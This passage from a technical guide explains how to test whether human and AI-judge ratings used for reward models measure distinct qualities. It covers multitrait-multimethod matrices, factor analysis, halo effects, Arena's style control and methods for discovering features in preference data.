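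High reliability doesn't make an AI judge accurate either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that when a judge's errors cluster, they can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability coefficient, without any gain in accuracy. The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* were stable, scoring 0.945 out of 1 for keeping their verdict when only a text's style changed, but they scored 0.319 for responding when its meaning changed. They usually noticed when a claim was changed to cover more cases but often missed when it was made more definite.

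The choice of replies affects all these figures. If nearly every reply in the sample is accurate, accuracy scores vary little, which lowers their reliability and their correlations with everything else. Campbell and Fiske thought it especially misleading when some dimensions have a restricted range and others don't. The developer should therefore check that the sample contains clearly good and clearly bad replies on every dimension.

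### Models with trait and method factors

Researchers can also estimate the influence of dimensions and methods directly, using confirmatory factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved variable that explains why several ratings correlate, and "confirmatory" means that the researcher decides in advance which ratings depend on which factor. (Exploratory analysis, which looks for the number of factors, is a separate task.) In the fullest model, each rating depends on one factor for its dimension and one for its method:

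rating = λ × dimension + γ × method + error

The doctors' accuracy ratings, for example, load on an accuracy factor and a doctors factor. A large γ means the method strongly influences the rating. The dimension factors can correlate with one another, and so can the method factors, but dimension factors don't correlate with method factors.

The worked matrix is too small to estimate this model. Six sets of ratings give 21 variances and covariances, but the model has 22 unknowns: six λs, six γs, six error variances, three correlations between dimensions and one between methods. With a third method, there would be 45 variances and covariances for 33 unknowns.

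Marsh and colleagues report that, even then, the software often finds no stable solution or returns an impossible one, such as one with negative error variances. This happens even with data simulated from the model itself.

All the ratings may rise together because the dimensions are related or because the methods are. Campbell and Fiske discussed a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, the form of the questions for 21.5% and their content for only 11.5%. The general factor might have been practical experience with machines or skill at taking multiple-choice tests. They concluded that nobody could interpret the general factor without more distinct methods and less closely related traits.

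The psychologist Michael Eid developed a more stable model with one fewer method factor. The researcher picks one method as the reference, such as the doctors' ratings, and gives it no method factor. The accuracy factor then represents accuracy as doctors rate it, and the AI judge's method factor captures what its ratings have in common beyond what the doctors' ratings predict.

The worked matrix allows a rough version of this. If we predict each of the AI judge's scores from the doctors' score on the same dimension, the prediction errors for empathy and accuracy correlate at 0.80, as do those for empathy and completeness. The errors for accuracy and completeness correlate at 0.79. When the AI judge scores a reply higher than predicted on one dimension, it tends to do so on the others by about the same amount, as we would expect from halo. Some of this may be real quality that the doctors'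 noisy ratings missed, and a full factor analysis with several questions per dimension would reduce that problem.

Eid's model leaves the doctors' own halo in the dimension factors, and its results would be different if the AI judge were the reference. Other simplified models make the method factors uncorrelated, or replace them with correlated errors. Marsh and colleagues say that experts haven't agreed on which model is best.

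Their own proposal applies Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to correlations between factors. Raters answer several questions about each dimension, such as whether the reply acknowledges the patient's fear and whether its tone is kind. A factor analysis then estimates a separate factor for each combination of dimension and method, which removes much of the noise. The researcher can test whether the average validity value is higher than the average baseline, with a standard error for the difference. In the raw worked matrix, the average validity value is 0.52, the average baseline is 0.40, and the average correlation within methods is 0.75.

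### A matrix for summaries

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, applied the matrix to ratings of machine-written text as part of their MetricEval framework. Seventeen models had written 1,700 summaries of news articles, and three experts had rated them for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers first treated each expert as a separate method.

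Different experts' ratings of the same dimension correlated at 0.68 to 0.81 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but at 0.40 to 0.63 for fluency. Ratings of coherence and relevance by the same expert correlated at 0.65 to 0.71. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating the same underlying quality in both cases.

Fluency looks at least as doubtful in their matrix. One expert's fluency ratings correlated at 0.53 with a second expert's fluency ratings but at 0.74 with the second expert's relevance ratings, so they fail even the cross-method comparison. The published correlations give an HTMT of about 0.85 for coherence and relevance and 0.90 for fluency and relevance. These ratios are approximate because the researchers used Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in rank order.

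In a confirmatory factor analysis of the ratings, the coherence and relevance factors again correlated strongly, at 0.86, but the fluency and relevance factors correlated at only 0.53. The model had one factor for each of the four dimensions and fitted the data well. However, it had no method factors, so any halo effect in an individual expert's ratings could have raised the correlations between dimensions.

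A second matrix compared the experts' combined ratings with those of two AI judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored one dimension at a time using the G-Eval method. Between the experts and GPT-4, the validity values ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. But only consistency passed both the cross-method and the within-method comparisons, and its narrowest margin was 0.72 against 0.71. GPT-4's coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, at 0.75 with their fluency ratings and at 0.90 with GPT-4's own relevance scores. A reward built from GPT-4's coherence scores would therefore also have rewarded fluency and relevance to a large extent.

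When the two AI judges rated the same dimension, their agreement was only 0.51 to 0.69, lower than GPT-4's agreement with the experts. So AI judges of very different ability can count as different methods, even when they come from the same company and use the same instructions. Both models are now old, and current judges may separate the dimensions better.

### Matrices for simulated personalities

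Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used the matrix to study how language models express personality. They gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and required correlations between measures of the same trait to exceed those between measures of different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Evidence of validity was stronger for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. The two methods were fairly similar, since both questionnaires asked a model to rate statements.

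*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used more varied methods. A language model played a particular person and answered 18 questions about that person's personality. It then chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, where each option had a fixed score, and wrote 18 free answers, which an AI judge scored. All three methods measured six traits, such as respectfulness and assertiveness.

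One set of 75 characters and public figures allowed 360 tests, each for one trait and one pair of methods:

| Criterion | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Convergence | 99% |
| Cross-method comparison | 79% |
| Within-method comparison | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

Personas based on real users' conversations with chatbots passed all three criteria in 75% of tests on one dataset and 63% on another. The failures were concentrated in certain traits, which a single pass rate would not show. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination passed the within-method comparison in only 18% of its tests on the 75 characters and public figures.

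These results are much better than most of those Campbell and Fiske collected, but the same model produced the answers for all three methods. A tendency of that model could raise the agreement between the methods, and the researchers say they can't rule this out. The tests also reused the same 75 personas with different models and descriptions, so they aren't 360 independent pieces of evidence.

### The missing matrix for preference data

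Nobody appears to have published a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for the preference data used to train reward models. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents a "matrix" that sorts nine measures of language models by trait and method, but it lacks the correlations that make up a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

PRISM comes closest, because participants rated how well their preferred response performed on seven attributes and how much each attribute mattered to their choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that the two ratings correlated highly for fluency, factuality and helpfulness, but much less for safety. The performance ratings for the first three attributes were also strongly related to one another.

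The performance ratings and the reason ratings aren't really two methods of measuring one dimension, because a response can be perfectly safe without safety being the reason for choosing it. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, safety averaged 85 out of 100 for performance but 72 as a reason. The same people also gave both ratings together, and they rated only the response they had liked best, which leaves out poor responses and restricts the range of scores.

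A developer could fill this gap with the eight constructed versions of each reply. Ratings from doctors and an AI judge would provide two methods, and expert counts the third that the full factor model needs. Because the dimensions are uncorrelated in those versions, any correlation between the scores would have to come from the raters or from side effects of the rewriting.

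## Use factor analysis to find how many dimensions the ratings contain

The multitrait-multimethod matrix tests dimensions that a developer has already named. Developers use factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying variables that could produce the correlations between ratings. If doctors answer thirty questions about each reply and two factors reproduce nearly all the correlations, the thirty answers mostly reflect two underlying variables.

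### The model, worked on three ratings

The model with dimension and method factors in the previous section was one case of a general formula:

rating = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error

The error includes random noise and anything real that only one rating measures. If the ratings and factors all have a variance of 1 and the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two ratings is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor.

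In the worked matrix, the doctors' ratings correlated at 0.70 for empathy and accuracy, 0.65 for empathy and completeness, and 0.72 for accuracy and completeness. With a single factor, each correlation must be the product of two loadings. The squared empathy loading is therefore 0.70 × 0.65 / 0.72 = 0.632, and the loading is 0.795. The same calculation gives 0.881 for accuracy and 0.818 for completeness. Multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces all three correlations exactly.

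The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix give a quicker summary. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the standardized ratings can have when the squared weights add up to 1. Three uncorrelated ratings would have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, and three identical ones would have 3, 0 and 0. The doctors' ratings have 2.38, 0.35 and 0.27, so one weighted sum accounts for 79% of the total variance.

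The exact fit is only weak evidence that the doctors rated a single quality, because a model with three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The model also couldn't have found a separate factor for each dimension, because a factor is estimated from what several ratings have in common, and each dimension had only one rating.

At a reliability of 0.80, noise makes up 20% of the variance in each rating. The shared factor accounts for 63% of the variance in empathy, which leaves 17% that is repeatable and specific to empathy. The figure is 13% for completeness but only 2% for accuracy, so the doctors' accuracy ratings contained almost no repeatable information beyond the shared factor.

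### Halo and real general quality fit equally well

The shared factor could be halo or a real tendency for good replies to be good in every respect. Both explanations, and any mixture of them, lead to the same equation with the same loadings. For example, a correlation of 0.70 could be 0.35 from real quality and 0.35 from halo. Rating more replies would measure the correlation more precisely but wouldn't separate the two sources.

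A high raw correlation is therefore poor evidence of halo. In the study of AI essay judges, Sunkavalli found that raw scores for the five competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, and attributed most of the correlation to real differences in writing ability.

Separating the two explanations requires data in which one changes and the other doesn't. A second method of measurement can provide this, as in the matrix. So can having different doctors rate different dimensions. One doctor's impression of a reply's empathy then can't affect its accuracy rating, so a drop in the correlation from 0.70 to, say, 0.40 would be a sign of halo. Some halo could remain if the doctors all liked the same replies for the same irrelevant reason.

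The clearest evidence that general quality can affect a rating meant to measure something else comes from responses whose true difference is known. For *APM*, a benchmark for adapting a model's style to its user, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) asked an AI judge how well two models' responses to 100 prompts suited a particular user. Neither model had any information about that user, so neither could have personalised its responses. The judge still scored the smaller model 16 to 30% lower on personalisation, depending on how the question was asked.

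### Choosing the number of factors

To look for separate factors, a developer needs several questions about each dimension, as in the proposal by Marsh and colleagues. Asking three questions about each of three dimensions gives nine ratings.

Exploratory factor analysis lets every rating load on every factor, and the researcher chooses the number of factors after looking at the data. The previous section used the alternative, confirmatory analysis. With nine questions and three factors, a confirmatory model has only nine loadings and three correlations between factors to reproduce the 36 correlations between questions, so it can fail to fit the data, unlike the model with three ratings.

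Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, is a common way to choose how many factors to keep. The researcher generates many sets of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real data, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than nearly all the matching random ones. For 400 replies and three ratings, the largest random eigenvalue would rarely exceed 1.15, so the researcher would keep the doctors' factor with an eigenvalue of 2.38 and drop the one with 0.35. An older rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which tends to keep too many because random data always produce some eigenvalues above 1.

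Spohn and colleagues used parallel analysis to choose the style traits for their benchmark. An AI judge scored 10,000 responses on 112 traits, such as "casual" and "persuasive". They dropped 24 traits on which nearly every response got the same score. In the remaining 88, they found 12 dimensions above the level of chance, which together accounted for 62% of the variance. So an AI judge's ratings don't always reflect only one general impression. But these traits describe style, and most have no obviously better end, so a general impression has less effect on their scores. All the scores also came from one judge, so some of the 12 dimensions could be specific to that judge.

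Their results also suggest that "empathy" might not be a single dimension, because "reassuring" was among the leading traits of a dimension centred on "gentle", while "validating" was among those of a dimension centred on "collaborative".

Guessing the number of factors from a table of correlations is unreliable. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that five criteria for judging AI agents' work correlated at 0.45 to 0.74, averaging about 0.60, over 210 attempts. The paper infers two or three factors but leaves the factor analysis for later. Correlations in that range imply a first eigenvalue of at least 3.4 out of 5 and no other above about 1, so the usual rules would suggest one factor. Even if there is only one factor, the criteria needn't be redundant. Each contributed something distinct to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work, because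 a single serious fault could get otherwise good work rejected.

### Rotation and impossible results

With two or more factors, the data don't determine a unique set of loadings, which is the same ambiguity that single preference labels had. Suppose a question about kindness has loadings of 0.6 and 0.6 on two uncorrelated factors, and a question about errors has loadings of 0.6 and −0.6. The correlation between the two questions is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to about 0.85 and 0 for kindness, and 0 and 0.85 for errors. The correlation is still 0, and the model explains as much of each rating as before. But a researcher might call the factors "general quality" and "warmth over accuracy" before the rotation, and "empathy" and "accuracy" after it.

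Researchers usually choose the version that is easiest to interpret, but this doesn't show that its factors are the real ones. Varimax rotation, which Spohn and colleagues used, keeps the factors uncorrelated and, as far as possible, gives each one a few large loadings and many small ones. Promax rotation aims for the same pattern but lets the factors correlate. Correlated factors are more plausible for qualities such as empathy and accuracy, because a better model may improve both.

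Sometimes the calculation gives an impossible answer. If the doctors' empathy and completeness ratings had correlated at 0.45 instead of 0.65, the square of the accuracy loading would have been 0.70 × 0.72 / 0.45 = 1.12. The factor would explain 112% of the variance in accuracy, leaving an error variance of −0.12. Statisticians call a negative error variance a Heywood case. It often means the model has the wrong number of factors, though a small sample can also cause it. A correlation above 1 between two factors is a similar warning.

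### Thirty measures, four dimensions

Both kinds of impossible result appeared in the pilot for HUMAINE, a large comparison of AI models by the research company Prolific. In the pilot, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 514 people each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or a trip, with a different model for each. They rated each conversation on 30 measures. Seven were broad, such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, 21 were narrower aspects of those seven, and two stood alone.

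Four eigenvalues exceeded 1. The researchers tried exploratory models with three, four and five factors, using promax rotation, and found Heywood cases in the three- and five-factor models. They also ran a confirmatory analysis of the five dimensions they had expected: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, so the participants' answers provided no evidence that these were separate dimensions.

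Petrova and colleagues settled on four dimensions: task performance and reasoning; fluidity and adaptiveness; communication style; and trust, ethics and safety. That choice was partly a matter of judgment, since they observed that adaptiveness also merged with task performance but kept the two separate. They don't report a confirmatory test of the final four dimensions or the correlations between them.

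The reported Cronbach's alpha for each dimension is high, from 0.89 to 0.97. Alpha rises with the number of questions in a scale and with the average correlation between them. It shows how consistently the questions within a scale go together, but not how they relate to questions in other scales.

High alphas don't show that two scales measure different qualities. If sixteen questions all measure the same quality and correlate with one another at 0.80, a researcher can split them at random into two scales of eight, give the scales different names, and get an alpha of 0.97 for each. A high alpha also doesn't show that a scale measures only one quality. Four questions about empathy and four about accuracy, with correlations of 0.80 within each set and zero between the sets, would together have an alpha of 0.81.

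Like other measures of reliability, alpha depends on which responses are judged. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a simulation of an AI judge that got 4.7% of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong. The version of alpha for such verdicts ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the responses differed in quality.

In HUMAINE's main study, 23,404 people compared 28 models in pairs on the four dimensions and chose an overall winner. They called 65% of the comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% a tie overall. So in at least 55% of comparisons, people chose an overall winner while seeing no difference on that dimension. Participants picked their own topics, and Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom test a model's safety. The models may also have been about equally safe. Either way, the overall choices can't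 have contained much information about this dimension.

Some models did rank differently across the dimensions. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on communication style and on fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second on fluidity but twelfth on trust.

### Two different failures on Arena-Hard Auto

AI judges can fail to separate criteria, and can also fail to base their overall verdict on them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for both problems in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers to 500 difficult questions with a baseline model's answers. They had four judges compare each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict.

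The ratings hardly distinguished between the criteria. Averaged over the four judges, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. Part of this overlap was built into the instructions, which defined correctness to include following any request about style or formatting, and said that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

To test for the second problem, the researchers predicted each overall verdict from the five criterion scores, allowing for curved relationships and for interactions between criteria. The table shows how much of the variance in the verdicts these predictions left unexplained.

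| Judge | Unexplained variance in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60 to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87 to 90% |

When criteria overlap, a developer can sharpen the definitions or merge the scores. When the judge's verdict doesn't follow from the criteria, better definitions may not help, because the judge is relying on something other than the criteria or deciding partly at random. The developer could instead ignore the verdict and combine the criterion scores with a fixed formula.

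Some of the unexplained variance may be legitimate. The judge was told to decide how much each criterion should count for each task, but the regression used one set of weights for all questions. A judge could follow these instructions perfectly by relying only on correctness for half the questions and only on style for the rest. If the two criteria are uncorrelated, the regression would leave half the variance in that judge's verdicts unexplained. If they correlate at 0.93 across individual verdicts, it would leave less than 4%. Varying weights can therefore account for much of the unexplained variance only if the criteria correlate much less across individual verdicts than the published correlations suggest.

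Missing scores may have added noise too. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of its judgments, often because it answered "N/A", and the researchers recorded missing scores as no preference.

Arena-Hard Auto's published rankings don't show any of this. The benchmark turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to give each AI model one score, which Feuer and colleagues call an Elo score. When they repeated the regression on these scores, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance.

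Averaging alone could produce most of that change. Suppose the criteria explain 10% of the variance in single verdicts, all of it through differences between models that hold across questions, and the rest is independent noise. In averages over 500 questions, the same criteria would explain 98%. The fit also used only about a dozen models, so five criteria could have matched their scores closely by chance.

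Averaging out noise is reasonable when the aim is to rank models. But a reward model trains on single judgments, which can be poor even when the ranking is stable. All four judges are old and current ones may do much better, so the two tests are more useful today than the percentages.

### Across models or within a prompt

A correlation between two criteria can be calculated across models, replies, people or single judgments, and changing this unit can reverse the correlation. In this invented example, three models each answer two prompts, and doctors rate the answers from one to seven.

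| | Prompt 1: empathy | Prompt 1: accuracy | Prompt 2: empathy | Prompt 2: accuracy | Average empathy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Middling model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strong model | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Within each prompt, the more empathetic answer is always less accurate, and the correlation between empathy and accuracy is −1. Across the models' averages, the correlation is +1, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that empathy and accuracy were the same thing.

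The example is extreme, but a milder version is probably common. Suppose each score is the sum of the model's general ability, with a variance of 0.25, and a part specific to that answer and criterion, with a variance of 1. Two criteria will then correlate at 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 across different models' answers to one prompt. If we average each model's scores over 500 prompts, the specific part almost vanishes, and the correlation rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/500) = 0.99.

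Feuer and colleagues don't explicitly say whether their correlations above 0.93 are over models or over single judgments. One of their sets of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Almost any two criteria would rank models that different in a similar order. They also found that scoring one criterion at a time changed the scores a great deal but largely preserved the ranking of models. We would expect this if the ranking mostly reflects general ability, and it doesn't show whether the judges can separate the criteria on a given pair of answers.

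The same doubt applies to the HUMAINE pilot. Petrova and colleagues adjusted the ratings statistically to represent the US population, but they don't state whether they computed the correlations across people, models or some other unit. People who rate everything generously would raise every correlation across people, just as strong models raise every correlation across models. The news summary matrix in the previous section has a similar problem because it pooled summaries from seventeen models of varying quality.

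Correlations estimated from only a few models are also imprecise. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) uses seven models to test whether six measures of reasoning are distinct. With seven independent models, an observed correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. The models weren't fully independent, since some belonged to the same families, and the paper calls its results indicative rather than conclusive.

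Preference judgments compare replies to the same prompt, so the differences that matter for a reward model are those among replies to one prompt. To isolate them, a developer can subtract each prompt's average from its ratings before the factor analysis, and each rater's average too if some raters are harsher than others. Repeating the analysis on replies from a single model is also useful. During reinforcement learning, every reply comes from the model in training, so differences between strong and weak models no longer make the dimensions correlate.

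### Factor models for comparisons

Factor analysis of ratings needs scores, but much preference data contains only choices. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of choice in which each option's utility is normally distributed across people, and each person picks the option with the higher utility. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, showed how to estimate such models with ordinary statistical software and how to model the utilities as depending on underlying factors.

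Suppose many judges compare the same set of replies, and that judges differ in how much they value warmth. The utility of reply A to a particular judge is

t_A = μ_A + λ_A × taste for warmth + ε_A

where μ_A is the reply's average utility, λ_A its loading and ε_A whatever is particular to this judge and this reply. The choice between A and B depends on the difference:

t_A − t_B = (μ_A − μ_B) + (λ_A − λ_B) × taste for warmth + (ε_A − ε_B) + e

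The extra error e allows for judges who contradict themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Only the difference between the loadings matters, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.3 predict the same choices as 0.6 and 0. As with Bradley-Terry scores, raising a judge's utility for every reply by the same amount doesn't change the judge's choices. If the utilities of all the replies are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, adding a shared component with a variance of 1 raises every correlation to 0.5. The differences between the utilities stay the same, so no number of choices could show whether the correlations are 0 or 0.5.

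Analysts therefore have to fix some values arbitrarily. Maydeu-Olivares and Brown (2010), in *Item response modeling of paired comparison and ranking data*, set the last option's loadings to 0, its unique variance to 1 and its average utility to 0. With those restrictions, estimating one factor requires at least five options, two factors six, three factors eight and four factors nine. In their simulations, samples as small as 200 people gave accurate estimates of the options' properties.

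Five replies to one prompt form ten pairs, so 200 judges would have to make 2,000 comparisons to estimate one factor. Ordinary preference datasets have far fewer comparisons per prompt. The factor would describe a difference in taste between judges, so if every judge valued accuracy equally, accuracy would affect the average utilities but would not appear as a factor.

Comparisons can still reduce halo, depending on what the judge compares. If a doctor compares two replies on accuracy, the doctor's general impression of each reply can affect the choice. If the doctor instead decides whether "kind" or "accurate" better describes reply A, the general impression cancels out because it affects both words equally. Maydeu-Olivares and Brown recommend this second format for questionnaires partly because it reduces halo.

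The drawback is that real general quality cancels out as well. A reply that deserves five for empathy, four for accuracy and three for completeness produces the same order as one that deserves three, two and one. Psychologists call such scores *ipsative* because they compare a person's or a reply's qualities only with one another. *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* (Jansen and Schulze, 2023) reviews Thurstonian models that can recover *normative* scores, which allow comparisons between people. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses such a model to estimate language models' scores on five personality traits from choices between statements.

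Recovering the level of each quality depends on having statements that reflect their dimensions with different strengths. If "kind" and "accurate" have equal loadings, the choice between them depends only on the difference between the two qualities. *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* warns that when a test measures only two traits and presents statements in pairs, the analyst must fix some loadings at their true values, which nobody knows in practice. As a remedy, it studies collecting ordinary ratings alongside the choices. A developer could likewise have doctors score some of the replies they compare.

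## Recover dimensions when only the overall choice was recorded

Most preference datasets contain no ratings of empathy, accuracy or completeness, and rating millions of old responses would be expensive. An analyst can't recover these dimensions from the labels alone, but the datasets usually include the text of both responses. The analyst can measure how the two texts differ and then use logistic regression to estimate how each difference relates to the choices. Deciding which differences to measure is the hard part. The analyst can name them in advance, discover them in the texts, or take them from a language model's internal representation of the texts.

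### Add named features to the Bradley-Terry model

Arena ranks AI models by visitors' votes, and visitors tend to favour long, formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the regression behind it, which adds style differences to the usual difference in strength:

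log-odds that the left answer wins = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each β is a model's strength, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight of that difference. The first version had four style features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a 20-token difference counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

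The β terms account for each model's average quality, so the weight of length depends mainly on how the votes between the same two models change when one happens to write more.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues published the coefficients for a later version that also included emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The coefficients were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Those for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning for one unit of a feature, on a scale that makes the features comparable. If two equally strong models write answers that otherwise match, one extra unit of length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.238)) = 56%. One extra unit of headers raises it only to 50.7%.

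Raw win rates would have given a different impression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects which models wrote the very positive answers and how long those answers were.

### Why controlling for length can remove completeness

When Arena first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The new ranking is an improvement if voters had been rewarding padding. But a longer answer may also win because it contains more of what the user needs. For example, reply A to the patient is longer than reply B partly because it includes the advice to book a colonoscopy.

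Suppose judges give completeness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, and that, between any two models, each extra unit of length comes with 0.6 extra points of completeness on average. In a regression without completeness, omitted-variable bias will give length a weight of about 0.6. If a model's answers are on average one point more complete than a rival's, and one unit longer as a result, its true advantage is 1, so it should win 73% of the time. Style control attributes 0.6 of that advantage to length, even though all of it comes from completeness, and leaves 0.4 for the model, for a predicted win rate of 60% at equal length.

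Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that length may correlate with substantive quality and that their analysis is observational. They hope to run randomised trials. The same risk applies to length corrections in reward models such as ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately. An analyst who has completeness ratings for even some of the answers can add them to the regression and see how much the weight on length shrinks.

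Some features are safer to control for. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a feature to control for each bias. Controlling for screen position loses nothing, because position isn't a quality of the answer. Controlling for organisation is less clearly safe, because a model from the same organisation might continue the conversation more smoothly, which users could reasonably value. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another public leaderboard, which controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

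The weights also depend on the task. In August 2025 Arena went back to the standard Bradley-Terry model for its ranking of search-based answers, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. *Arena-Rank*, an open-source package from Arena (then called LMArena), includes the extension for extra features, so developers can estimate the weights on other data.

### Have an AI judge compare named traits

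A program can count headers, but it can't count empathy. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had an AI judge decide which response in each pair showed a trait more, for a long list of traits such as politeness and confidence. They then compared the judge's verdicts with the human choices:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one response instead of calling a tie. Within those pairs, κ measures agreement with the human choices beyond chance. Here it equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. Strength runs from −1 to 1.

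Suppose the judge finds one response kinder in 40% of pairs, and people choose the kinder one in 65% of those. Kindness then has a κ of 0.30 and a relevance of 0.40, so its strength is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. If the judge finds one response more accurate in only 15% of pairs, but people choose it in 90% of those, the strength of accuracy is also 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. People follow accuracy much more closely when the responses differ in it, so κ and relevance are worth looking at separately.

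In 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024, structured formatting had the highest strength (0.17), followed by verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), and examples and confidence (0.10 each). Conciseness was −0.09. Each strength comes from a separate comparison, so a preference for long answers would raise the figure for any trait that often accompanies length, such as giving examples. The figure for correctness also depends on Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgments, which may sometimes reflect detail rather than accuracy. Findeis and colleagues explain that when they say people "encourage" a trait, they mean only a correlation.

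The method is more informative when several groups have judged the same pairs. In MultiPref, a dataset where two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each labelled about 10,000 pairs, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules. Noise could also explain these differences, because random choices pull every strength toward zero. For the five traits on which the groups differed most, the experts' figures were 6 to 16% closer to zero than the non-experts'. Noise would produce a fairly even reduction like this.

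### Discover the features in the texts

A list of traits named in advance can't include a preference that nobody suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extract the traits from the responses before looking at the choices.

They first turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and subtract response B's embedding from response A's. The individual numbers in the result have no obvious meaning. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to learn 32 features and reconstruct each difference from about four of them. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response using emojis. A positive value means response A shows the feature more, a negative value means B does, and zero means the feature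 is inactive. They train a separate network for each dataset. Adding more features produced near-duplicates and hardly improved predictions.

For the patient's pair, the active features might be "offers sympathy" and "recommends a next step". The error about cancer cells could easily go unnoticed, because it affects only a few words and may barely change the embedding.

Next, GPT-5 names each feature by describing what distinguishes the responses in five pairs with high values of that feature. A smaller model then checks the description by marking which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better, or neither. The correlation between those marks and the feature's values is the description's *fidelity*. The researchers generate five descriptions per feature, keep the one with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant. This test is lenient,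 since with 300 pairs and 32 features a correlation of about 0.18 would pass. Movva and colleagues report that most descriptions had high fidelity, but they recommend reading examples before trusting any of them.

Only the last step uses the choices. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate at equal length. This again removes any part of completeness that goes with length.

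### How much the discovered features explain

Movva and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random pair in which A won higher than one in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The discovered features reached 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the same choices reached 0.766. So about four active features per pair gave roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

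The features also kept 84% of the improvement that the full embeddings gave, which implies an AUC of about 0.70 for the embeddings. Most of the gap to the reward model therefore comes from the embeddings or the simple regression rather than from reducing 1,536 numbers to 32 features.

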